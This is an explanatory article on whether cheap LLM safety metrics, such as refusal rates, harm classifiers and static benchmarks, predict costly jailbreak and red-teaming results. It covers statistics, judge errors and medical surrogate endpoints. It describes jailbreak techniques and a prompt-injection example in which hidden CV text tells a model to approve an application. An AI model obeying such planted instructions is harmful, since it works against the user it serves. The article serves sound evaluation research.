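# Validating inexpensive safety metrics against costly attack-based ground truth

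## What are the cheap metrics, and what are they checked against?

Developers train large language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon or a fraud. People look for ways around these refusals, so developers and outside researchers test how well they hold. Some tests take far longer than others. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) reports that sending a model a harmful request unchanged took about one second on one Nvidia H100 GPU, while running six attacks on the same request took 1,731 seconds, or nearly half an hour.

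They worked with 300 harmful requests and 33 models. At those rates, the unchanged requests took five minutes of chip time per model and the attacks took six days. Attacking all 33 models would take a single chip more than half a year. Few research groups have the computing time to do that for every version of every model, so they report the number from the quicker test, and readers take it as a sign of how the model would fare in the longer one. A number used this way is a cheap metric, or proxy. The attack or expert effort whose result it replaces is the costly test. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that a good proxy score cannot reveal on its own that the proxy no longer tracks its target, so someone has to measure both.

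### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes it as an attack by the system's own user. People write some jailbreaks themselves, by giving the model a role to play or putting the request in an unusual form. Others come from an automated search, in which a program tries many variations and keeps the ones that bring the model closer to answering.

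In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model obeys as if the recruiter had written it. He says this happens because models predict the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and nothing inside them separates the user's instructions from the material they are reading. He thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix this.

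A count of refusals may be relevant to jailbreaks but have little to do with prompt injections, because an injected instruction can be a harmless sentence, such as "Approve this CV", that no safety training would make a model refuse. Prompt injections therefore need their own test sets.

### Three cheap metrics

The simplest metric is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines when a tester sends them unchanged. The crudest way to count refusals is to search each answer for stock phrases of apology or refusal. This method, one of three compared in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), counts an answer with none of the listed phrases as a success for the attacker. A tester can also measure the share of unchanged requests that the model fulfilled, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues,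 2026) calls the baseline attack success rate. The two shares need not add up to 100%, since a model can ramble without either refusing or helping.

A classifier score looks at what the answer contains. The classifier is a second model that reads the text and returns a number for how toxic or harmful it is, and the tester picks a cut-off. One of the classifiers that Nguyen and colleagues used had learned from pairs of answers in which people had marked the one they preferred for helpfulness and harmlessness, and any score above 0.5 counted as harmful. Another approach gives a general-purpose language model written marking instructions. Under StrongREJECT, a published scheme of this kind, the marker decides whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

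(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8.

A refusal scores zero whatever else it contains, and so does a non-refusal that earns the lowest rating for both specificity and convincingness. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625, which passes a cut-off of 0.5.

Static benchmarks are sets of test prompts fixed before the model or defence under test existed. Many contain known jailbreaks as well as plain requests. The tester runs every model through the same set and reports the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer. Ulurmak and Kurban find static benchmarks attractive because they are repeatable, so two laboratories can run the same set and compare results, which they could not do if each searched for failures separately.

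These metrics overlap in practice because static benchmarks and refusal rates both need a judge to classify each answer. The judge may be a list of phrases, a classifier, a language model or a person. Attack-based tests need a judge too, so its mistakes can affect both sides of a comparison.

### Two costly tests, and why neither finds the worst case

In an adaptive attack, the attacker sends a prompt, reads the model's response, revises the prompt and tries again. Success depends partly on access, since an attacker who can read the model's internal numbers has more information to work with than one who can only send it text. It also depends on the attack budget, meaning the attempts, computing time, money or hours available for each goal. Beyer and colleagues used 727 different prompts per harmful request and counted the request as broken if any one of them worked. One of their six attacks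 used templates that people had written in advance, so even a test with a large budget may not be entirely adaptive.

In expert elicitation, skilled people try to draw out a model's harmful outputs or its full capability. NIST lists targeted expert red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report a working attack) alongside broad automated tests.

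Either attack-based test gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could extract from the model. A successful attack shows that the model can produce the harmful answer, but a failed one shows only that this attacker, with these resources, found nothing. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could extract, and that an assessment can go out of date when someone invents a new attack.

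The bound holds only if the successes are real. A judge that scores nonsensical answers as helpful will make the measured success rate higher than the true one.

Almost every model would fail if the worst case were defined by what the best possible prompt could achieve, so that standard can't be used to compare models. NIST cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt exists that can trigger it. Attack-based tests can instead measure how much an attacker achieves with a given amount of effort. This is still useful because, as NIST argues, testing can close off many routes and so make an attack require more effort than would-be attackers are able or willing to put in.

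Even a metric that perfectly predicts the results of an attack-based test predicts only a lower bound on the system's vulnerability. If the attackers overlooked a weakness and the metric also misses it, the two results will agree and give false reassurance.

### Attack success rate, per attempt and per goal

Costly tests usually report an attack success rate, or ASR, and the name conceals a choice of unit. Suppose that a tester has ten harmful goals and makes ten attempts at each, and that exactly one attempt succeeds on each of four goals. Per attempt, the ASR is 4 out of 100, or 4%. Per goal, it is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues note that published figures mostly count goals, despite the word "attack" in the name. Written out, the per-goal rate with K attempts is

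ASR(K) = (goals with at least one success in K attempts) / (all goals).

This rate grows with K even if the attack gets no better. Let each attempt at a goal succeed with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 60% in 90 attempts and about 98% in 392.

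The figure of 392 comes from a dispute over a jailbreak that varies the settings a model uses to pick its words. Huang and colleagues, who introduced it, reported an ASR of 89%, against 31% for an older method. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method drew 392 answers per goal and counted as a success if the best one passed, while the old method got a single answer. Both rates are correct, but they do not show which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

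The formula also has limits, because real goals differ in difficulty. If the average p is 1%, 90 attempts per goal break about 60% of goals when each attempt has a 1% chance of success, but only 1% of goals when one goal in a hundred always breaks and the rest never do. More attempts would not help in the second case. When attempts are independent, using the average p therefore overestimates the share of goals broken if difficulty varies. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they raised the randomness of answers from Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% over most of the range, but the success rate of the best of 49 answers rose because more goals had moved from almost no chance of success to a small one. Ulurmak and Kurban stress that real attempts are often not independent either. Near-copies of a failed prompt tend to fail together,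 whereas an adaptive attacker learns from each failure and may succeed more often than the formula predicts.

Cheap metrics also depend on K, the number of answers sampled per request, though testers seldom mention it. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 fifty harmful requests unchanged. With one answer per request, a language model judge using the StrongREJECT criteria found no harmful answers, which gives a refusal rate of 100%. With 100 answers per request, at the software's default randomness setting, the same judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the share at about 42%.

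An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without the conditions under which it was measured. Ulurmak and Kurban want researchers to report, for every safety test, what counts as harmful, what access the attacker has, how many attempts are allowed, when the attempts stop, and how the judge treats partial answers. They also want researchers to report how often the model refuses innocent requests, along with its exact version and settings.

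### Level, order and threshold

"Does the cheap metric predict the costly test?" is really three questions, and a metric can do well on one and badly on another.

The most demanding task is to predict the level of the attack-based result from the safety metric, which is necessary for estimating how often a real attacker would succeed. Predicting order is less demanding because it requires only knowing which of two models will resist attacks better. That is enough for choosing between suppliers or between successive versions of a model in training. Release decisions usually depend on predicting whether the attack-based result will fall on the right side of a threshold, such as an attack success rate (ASR) of 5%.

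Suppose that three models comply with 0.5%, 1% and 2% of plain harmful requests, and that a set of attacks succeeds on 20%, 60% and 95% of goals, respectively. Compliance with plain requests ranks the models correctly, but nobody could have predicted the 60% attack success rate from the 1% compliance rate. Beyer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared model families. Plain requests ranked the models well, but a straight line fit the relationship between compliance and attack success poorly.

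A ranking doesn't show whether a model meets a threshold either, since the best of ten models may still fail. Rankings become more useful after the attack-based test has been run on a model close to the threshold, because a metric that ranks reliably can then place other models above or below that one. Conversely, a metric might misorder models within a group of five weak ones and a group of five strong ones without ever confusing the two groups. These errors would lower its rank correlation (a measure of how far two metrics put models in the same order), but the metric would still work well for a threshold between the groups.

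### A current example: the MLCommons benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few published tests to report results for both plain requests and attacks on the same models under the same rules. It covers eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, released it in October 2026. The testers chose 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven categories of harm. They sent every request to every model unaltered, then disguised it with known jailbreaks and sent it again with the same settings and the same judge. The share of unsafe answers was 11.08% for the plain requests and 18.65% for the disguised ones. Maple, Yucel and colleagues call the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the Resilience Gap. Both percentages are shares of answers, so they are not comparable with a per-goal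 rate such as the one Beyer and colleagues used.

Comparing the baseline and under-attack rates separates models that were already unsafe from those whose safeguards failed under attack. The under-attack rate is still a static benchmark score rather than attack-based ground truth, because the attacks are a fixed, confidential set of single messages that don't adapt to the model under test. Three of the eight models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than at baseline. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have misunderstood the disguised requests or recognised the disguise, or that the judge may have misread the answers. Whatever the reason, the under-attack rate cannot be the worst case for these three models, because an attacker could also send the requests undisguised.

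Baseline rates, measured on plain requests, differ from the rates under attack in level and, to a good extent, in how they order the categories of harm. Baseline rates range from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content, but under attack those two categories are nearly equal, at 16.67% and 17.67%. Across all eleven categories, the published rates give a rank correlation of only about 0.5 between baseline and attack, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This correlation compares categories, with results pooled over eight models, so it doesn't show how well a baseline ranks models.

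The same distinction applies to the benchmark's grades. Because the judge makes errors, Maple and colleagues advise against reading the absolute rates as precise, but they consider the judge consistent enough for relative grading. Four of the five grades therefore depend on how a model compares with a reference system. The top grade, "Excellent", uses an absolute threshold of at most 0.1% unsafe answers. At baseline each model answers 264 requests, so a single unsafe answer is 0.38% and a model must give none to earn the grade. Yet a model with a true rate of 0.2%, twice the limit, would have about a 59% chance of giving no unsafe answers to 264 independent requests.

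## How is a cheap metric validated?

Researchers validate a cheap metric by running it and the attack-based test on the same models, then measuring how well the metric predicts the attack results.

### The basic design

Researchers start by choosing the models, or versions of one model with different defences. The choice should match the decision the metric will inform. Beyer and colleagues separately compared models from different developers, variants of a single Llama 3 model, and copies of one model saved at different stages of safety training. A company choosing a supplier needs the comparison between developers, while a team deciding when to stop training needs the one between saved copies.

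The researchers then run both tests on every model, using the same harmful requests and the same judge. If the metric used requests about fraud and the attacks used requests about weapons, a mismatch might come from the topics rather than the metric. Beyer and colleagues used one set of requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two separate classifiers flagged it. They also set each model to always choose its most likely next word, which removes most of the randomness from its answers.

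Next, the researchers plot each model as a point, with the metric's value on the horizontal axis and the attack result on the vertical axis. The plot is worth checking before any calculation because it shows curves, outliers and clusters that a single correlation coefficient hides. After calculating one or more coefficients, the researchers use the fitted relationship to predict attack results for models left out of the fit. This test comes closest to how people will use the metric, which is on models that nobody has attacked yet. Leaving out whole families of related models makes the test harder and fairer, because otherwise the fit may include a close relative of the model being predicted.

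### Three coefficients and a worked example

Pearson's coefficient, r, measures how close the points lie to a straight line. If x is a model's cheap result, y is its costly result, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the models, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²].

It equals 1 for a perfect rising line, −1 for a perfect falling line and 0 when there is no linear relationship.

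Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient calculated on ranks instead of scores. With n models, no ties, and a difference d between each model's two ranks, it simplifies to

1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

*MedGUIDE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical decisions, explains that Kendall's coefficient, τ, is based on whether the model in each pair that scores higher on one test also ranks higher on the other. It is the number of pairs in the same order on both tests minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, a τ of 0.8 means that the two tests agree on 90% of pairs.

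Take five invented models:

| Model | Harmful answers to plain requests | Goals broken by the full attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 10% |
| B | 0.5% | 35% |
| C | 1% | 60% |
| D | 4% | 97% |
| E | 40% | 100% |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, so Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are 1. Pearson's is only about 0.63 because the relationship, though strong, is curved. The best-fit straight line predicts that attacks will succeed on 48% of goals for model A, when the actual figure is 10%, and on an impossible 104% for model E. Replacing the plain-request rates with their logarithms raises Pearson's coefficient to 0.92. If models B and C swapped attack results, Spearman's coefficient would fall to 0.9 and Kendall's to 0.8.

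Testing a fit on models left out of it can reveal errors that the correlation doesn't. In the same data, the four models other than E have a Pearson coefficient of 0.92, but the line fitted to them predicts that attacks will break 806% of goals on model E, which is impossible.

### What distorts a coefficient

A coefficient depends on which models the researchers chose as well as on the metric. Suppose that the true relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, and that a new selection of models has k times the spread of cheap scores. The coefficient changes from r to

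kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²).

A metric whose correlation with the attack results is r = 0.6 would reach 0.91 if the models were three times as spread out and drop to 0.24 if they were a third as spread out. Adding a few models with no safety training can therefore produce a high correlation even when the metric barely distinguishes between well-defended models.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) gives an example of too narrow a range of scores. It tested whether ordinary benchmarks predict how well a model learns to grade answers. The correlations were relatively low on one category of the grading test, where every model scored between 90% and 95%. Leading models often have similar scores. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found this problem, called saturation, to be high or very high in 29 of them.

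Scores on safety metrics often cluster at the bottom of the scale, which is called a floor effect. Several of the Llama 3 variants that Beyer and colleagues tested gave almost no harmful answers to plain requests, and Pearson's coefficient for that group was only 0.62. Using few requests makes the problem worse. With 50 requests, a model that complies 1% of the time has a 61% chance of giving no harmful answers, and one that complies 0.5% of the time has a 78% chance. The two models would tie at zero in nearly half of such tests. Beyer and colleagues found that the relationship became very erratic when they used few requests, and they attributed this to the floor effect.

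If the attacks instead break every model, the inexpensive metric has no differences to predict. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes a related point about how strongly a failed attack indicates safety. An attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones is nine times as likely to fail on a safe model as on an unsafe one, so a failure is good evidence of safety. If it succeeds against 90% and 85%, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely on a safe model. Both attacks succeed against 90% of unsafe models, so a high success rate alone doesn't make an attack a good measure of safety.

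Random noise in either test lowers the coefficient:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of cheap metric × reliability of costly test).

Reliability here means the share of the variation between models' scores that comes from real differences between them. Suppose that models comply with 1% of plain requests on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and that the attack test has no noise. With 300 requests per model, the cheap metric's reliability is about 0.75, and a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as about 0.78. With 50 requests, the reliability is about 0.34, and the same correlation would appear as 0.52. Researchers who know the reliabilities of both tests can recover the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the reliabilities' product. The corrected figure describes a noise-free metric, however, so 0.52 is the relevant figure for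 someone who plans to use the 50-request version.

### Models from the same family

The usual formulas for uncertainty assume that each model is independent evidence. Many models are modified copies of one another, so they provide less information than the same number of independent models would.

Fisher's method gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation. It converts r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), goes 1.96 standard errors either way and converts back. For r = 0.94, which is the rank correlation that Beyer and colleagues report for plain requests across model families, 33 independent models would give an interval of 0.88 to 0.97. With six independent models it would be 0.54 to 0.99. (Intervals for rank correlations should be slightly wider, since Fisher derived the method for Pearson's coefficient.)

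The number six is relevant because their comparison covered six families. Roughly a third of all the models in the study were checkpoints that they had tuned themselves from a single Llama 3 model. Still, tuned copies can differ a lot in how well they resist attack, so counting only families is too pessimistic. Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average size of a group and ρ is the correlation within it. They divide the sample size by this number. Kaur applies it to test prompts written from shared templates, and the same reasoning gives a rough answer for models. Six families of 5.5 models each, with ρ = 0.5, have a design effect of 3.25, so 33 models count as about ten. The interval for r = 0.94 would then be about 0.76 to 0.99. That would still be a strong result, though it leaves room for a good many mistakes in ranking.

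It isn't always obvious which models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 public models that share Llama 7B's design and found six unrelated groups among them, each descended from a different model trained from scratch. The tests also linked Mistral's Miqu 70B to Meta's Llama 2 70B, two models that sorting by developer would have put in separate families.

Most studies have few models, which is a problem even when the models come from different families. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, warns that with 11 to 20 models, a common kind of significance test gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Many studies don't use statistical tests at all. According to a review that Ulurmak and Kurban cite, only 16% of 445 papers on benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

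### When are two success rates comparable?

All of these calculations rely on an attack success rate meaning the same thing for every model. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that it often doesn't. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, the range of harmful goals the test requests represent, and the conditions the attacker works under.

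*AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (2024), a workshop paper, argued that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. A later version of the argument allows comparison under two conditions. The underlying probabilities must make sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and the measured rates must be valid estimates of those probabilities (measurement validity).

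In a validation study, the coherence condition requires each test to be run the same way on every model, but the two tests can differ from each other. Beyer and colleagues, for instance, set a rate based on one answer per request against a rate based on hundreds of attempts. This doesn't break the condition, because a validation study doesn't depend on which of the two rates is higher. It compares models with each other on the plain requests, and again on the attacks. Making 700 attempts against models that are cheap to run and 100 against expensive ones would break the condition.

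An attack-based test may partly measure the same thing as the metric it is meant to validate. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model fifty times each, at a high randomness setting, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. Another team, using a different judge, had reported 88% for the most successful of 17 jailbreaks on that model. If much of an attack's success comes from the number of tries, the rate of harmful answers to plain requests should predict that success fairly well, because both tests measure how often the model complies with plain requests. Researchers can check for this by using the same number of plain attempts as attack attempts as a baseline.

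The choice of requests can also create false agreement between the two tests. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests about political activities from a published set of supposedly harmful requests. They judged that answering one of them would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly fine. A model that answers innocent requests will look unsafe both when asked plainly and when attacked, so the two tests will agree on those requests without measuring safety.

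Judge errors have a similar effect. If α is the true success probability, the judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes (the true positive rate) and it wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures (the false positive rate), then the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. On the first model, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model appears much less safe, even though the true rate and the judge's accuracy are the same for both. Chouldechova and colleagues also mention a real case in which two judges frequently mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways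 of responding for a harmful one but rarely did so with other models.

Such errors can produce a correlation even when the models are equally safe. For example, five models might each give harmful answers to 1% of plain requests and 50% of attacks. Suppose the judge flags every harmful answer, but also flags 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the harmless ones, depending on the model's writing style. The measured rates will then range from 1% to 20.8% for plain requests and from 50% to 60% for attacks, and the correlation between them will be exactly 1.

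This problem arises because both tests use the same judge. Using different judges would remove some of the shared error, but the two tests might then disagree because they defined harm differently. Requiring two classifiers to agree, as Beyer and colleagues did, should reduce false positives. However, both of their classifiers came from Meta's Llama series, as did many of the models they tested, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture tend to make the same mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model and attack method, which requires people to label a sample of answers from every combination.

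### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Even an accurate correlation across models may not show whether a new defence works, which is what developers care about most. Medical researchers met this problem long ago. When an outcome such as death takes years to observe, they measure something they can observe sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size, and call it a surrogate endpoint.

The best-known failure of a surrogate involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. US regulators approved both, and an estimated 500,000 Americans took them each year (Molenberghs, 2023, *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*). The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then compared the drugs with a placebo. It randomised only patients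 whose extra beats had already subsided on one of the study drugs, so by that measure the treatment had worked for all of them. After ten months on average, 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs had died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial (CAST, 1989, *Preliminary report*).

Patients with more extra heartbeats were in greater danger, but this correlation came from comparing different patients. Doctors had inferred from it that reducing a patient's extra beats would reduce that patient's danger. The drugs evidently harmed patients in a way that a count of heartbeats didn't capture.

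Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out what a surrogate would need in order to avoid this. He called a measurement a surrogate only if a test for a treatment's effect on it is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. In practice he required the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome, and he added a much stricter condition:

risk of the outcome, given the surrogate and the treatment = risk of the outcome, given the surrogate alone.

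Once we know how a patient's surrogate has changed over time, also knowing which treatment they received should not improve our estimate of their risk. The CAST drugs failed this condition because every patient's abnormal heartbeats had subsided at the start, but patients then died at different rates depending on what they took.

Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might be a useful surrogate when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) gives cholesterol as an example of a surrogate that worked for one class of drug but not another. Statins lower both cholesterol and the rate of heart attacks and similar events. Hormone therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, but it increased the number of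 cardiac events in a randomised trial.

For a language model, the treatment is a new defence, the surrogate is the cheap metric and the outcome is resistance to attack. Prentice's condition would require two models with the same refusal rate to resist attacks equally well, whatever defences they had. This could fail. Suppose that three models comply with 1%, 2% and 3% of plain harmful requests, and that attackers achieve 20%, 40% and 60% of their goals. The developer adds a filter that catches four out of five harmful requests in plain wording, which reduces compliance to 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.6%. The attackers never use plain wording, so their success rates stay the same. Across the three models, the correlation between compliance and attack success is 1 both before and after the filter is added. The cheap metric has improved by 80%, but the models are no safer against attack.

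*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* shows that a treatment can improve a surrogate while making the outcome worse, even when the two are correlated. The correlation is useful if the relationship is the same with and without the treatment, or if earlier studies let researchers predict how the treatment will change it. Researchers can rarely make that prediction, because each new treatment may change the relationship differently.

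Medical researchers now look for two kinds of evidence for a surrogate. The first is that patients with better surrogate results have better outcomes. The second is that, across many randomised trials, the treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. Agencies that assess treatments consider the second kind more important, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*. *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* reports that one of these agencies, Germany's IQWiG, treats a correlation of 0.7 or less between the effects as weak support and 0.85 or more as strong.

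An equivalent study of language models would apply a range of defences to several models, record how much each defence changed the cheap metric and the attack success rate, and correlate the changes. Beyer and colleagues took a step in this direction by comparing saved copies of a Llama 3 model after between 1 and 300 steps of circuit breaker training, which aims to disrupt a model's internal processing when it begins to produce something harmful. The cheap metric and the attack results generally moved together. But this comparison resembles a trial of one drug at several doses, so it supports using the cheap metric to decide how much circuit breaker training to do, and gives much less support for using it to choose between that training and a filter.

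### Validation without ground truth

Sometimes no suitable ground truth exists. For instance, a Norwegian public agency choosing a model to advise citizens would find no safety benchmark in Norwegian for its field. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) propose three checks for such cases and try them on SimpleAudit, their own scoring tool. In SimpleAudit, an auditor language model plays a user and questions the model under test over several turns. A judge model then rates the conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4, and the tool rescales the average rating to a score out of 100.

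The first test checks whether the score responds to a known difference in safety. It compares Qwen models of three sizes with copies that have lost their tendency to refuse. With reasonably capable auditors and judges, a random run of the original model outscored a random run of its altered copy 89% to 100% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

They then check whether the score depends mainly on the model under test. The model's identity accounted for 52% of the variation in scores, the auditor for 28% and the judge for 25%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the calculation for each factor sets aside the variation due to the other two. Finally, they check whether the score is stable. For the original models, the score from a single run was typically 8.3 points from the average of ten runs, while the average of nine runs was 0.9 points from it. Some of that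 improvement is automatic because the nine runs were among the ten.

Gautam and colleagues caution that passing these checks doesn't prove that a score reflects safety in real use. One reason to doubt the first check is that the altered copies differed from the originals in their willingness to refuse, so a simple count of refusals would probably pass easily. A validation study still needs to test whether that count predicts resistance to attack. The checks are better at rejecting bad metrics, such as one that mostly reflects the choice of judge.

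A stronger attacker gives a better estimate of how vulnerable a model is, but their results also suggest that a more moderate one may provide better ground truth for ranking models. When they used GPT-5 as the auditor, even the safe models scored so badly that the differences between them almost disappeared. They recommend matching the auditor's ability to that of the models under test.

They also did not trust rank correlation as a check on the judge, because a judge could rank models correctly while marking severe failures as minor. Instead, they counted how often a smaller judge gave a low-severity or passing grade to a conversation that GPT-5 had rated critical or high in severity. The smallest judge did so 44% of the time, and the two largest local judges did so about 10% of the time. When GPT-5 graded the conversations again, it did so 4% of the time.

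To test the whole method, Gautam and colleagues compared two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. Borealis scored higher at all four model sizes, by 0.8 to 14.2 points. The best Borealis model still scored only 43.7 out of 100, and 15.3% of its conversations received the worst possible rating.

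## Can the judge that scores harm be trusted?

A classifier that rates answers for harm can itself be an inexpensive safety metric, and most attack-based tests also use an automated judge to determine their results. It therefore makes sense to establish how closely judges agree with people before looking at how well any inexpensive metric performs.

Precision and recall describe that agreement. Precision is the share of the answers a judge flags that people also consider harmful. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. Low precision makes attacks look more successful than they were, and low recall makes them look less successful.

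### Toxicity scores

Early research on harmful outputs mostly studied insults and slurs, not dangerous instructions. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built a test from 100,000 sentences from the web. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt, which a model completed 25 times. Perspective API, a Google service for moderating online comments, then estimated the probability that each completion was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced at least one completion scoring 0.5 or more for 48% of the non-toxic prompts.

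Perspective was trained on human-written comments and was less accurate on model-generated text. When Gehman and colleagues labelled samples of 100 texts by hand, they agreed with Perspective on 88% of the human texts and 80% of those from GPT-2. *Why So Toxic?* (2022) compared Perspective with the majority vote of three authors on chatbot replies and found a precision of 0.53, meaning that nearly half of the replies it flagged were harmless, and a recall of 0.64.

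*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested whether lowering a model's Perspective score makes its text less toxic to human readers. The study used a model with 1.4 billion parameters and tried removing toxic documents from the training data, discarding toxic outputs, and steering generation away from toxic text. With all three methods together, the share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic completion fell from 44% to almost zero. At least three people rated each of 300 completions per version. On average, people also gave lower toxicity ratings to the versions with lower Perspective scores, so the score ranked the versions well.

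High scores for individual completions became a much less reliable sign of harm, though. In the most heavily filtered versions, people rated most completions that scored above 0.75 as harmless. In one version, 30% of completions that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

This can happen whenever developers use a classifier to reduce what it measures. Suppose that 90 of 100 flagged completions are toxic and 10 are false alarms. If filtering removes 85 of the toxic ones and 2 of the false alarms, 13 flagged completions remain and 8 of them are harmless. The classifier has not changed, but its precision has dropped from 90% to 38%.

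The human ratings were not very consistent either. Welbl and colleagues report an agreement of 0.49 between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Perspective API will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers will then be unable to score new models on the scale these studies used.

### Do toxicity scores predict attack success?

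No published study appears to have tested whether a toxicity score measured without an attack predicts how often attacks succeed. The closest is *Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks* (2024), which tried ten attacks on 13 models and ran an open-source toxicity classifier on the answers. The published averages give a rank correlation of about 0.68 between toxicity and attack success. But the classifier scored answers to the attacks, so getting the toxicity scores requires running the attacks. Attacks also succeeded most often against Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, at 34.6%, even though its answers were less toxic than average. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly reports that a model called DeepMath-Zero had a fairly high attack success rate but low toxicity.

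We can expect such cases because instructions for a fraud or a weapon can be polite. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran a toxicity classifier on 1,040 answers to attacked requests. It flagged three, none of which was among the 48 that a human reader had labelled as successful attacks. A toxicity score may still be useful for harassment or hate speech, where the wording itself does the harm.

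### Eight attacks under three judges

Most researchers now use judges that check for compliance with a harmful request, but these judges can disagree widely. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) using the same 50 harmful requests, for a pooled total of 150 cases per attack. They judged success in three ways: by keywords, by a classifier trained on human preferences, and by a larger model, Qwen3 30B, following the StrongREJECT instructions.

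| Type of attack | Keywords | Classifier | Language model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Rewording guided by another model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewording | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Gradient search | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Genetic search | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
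| Examples of compliance | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Attacks in low-resource languages, which have little training text, rank first under the keyword judge and last under the language model judge. Across all eight attacks, the rank correlation between the two judges' scores is about −0.5, so switching judges would tend to reverse the order for someone choosing attacks for a safety test.

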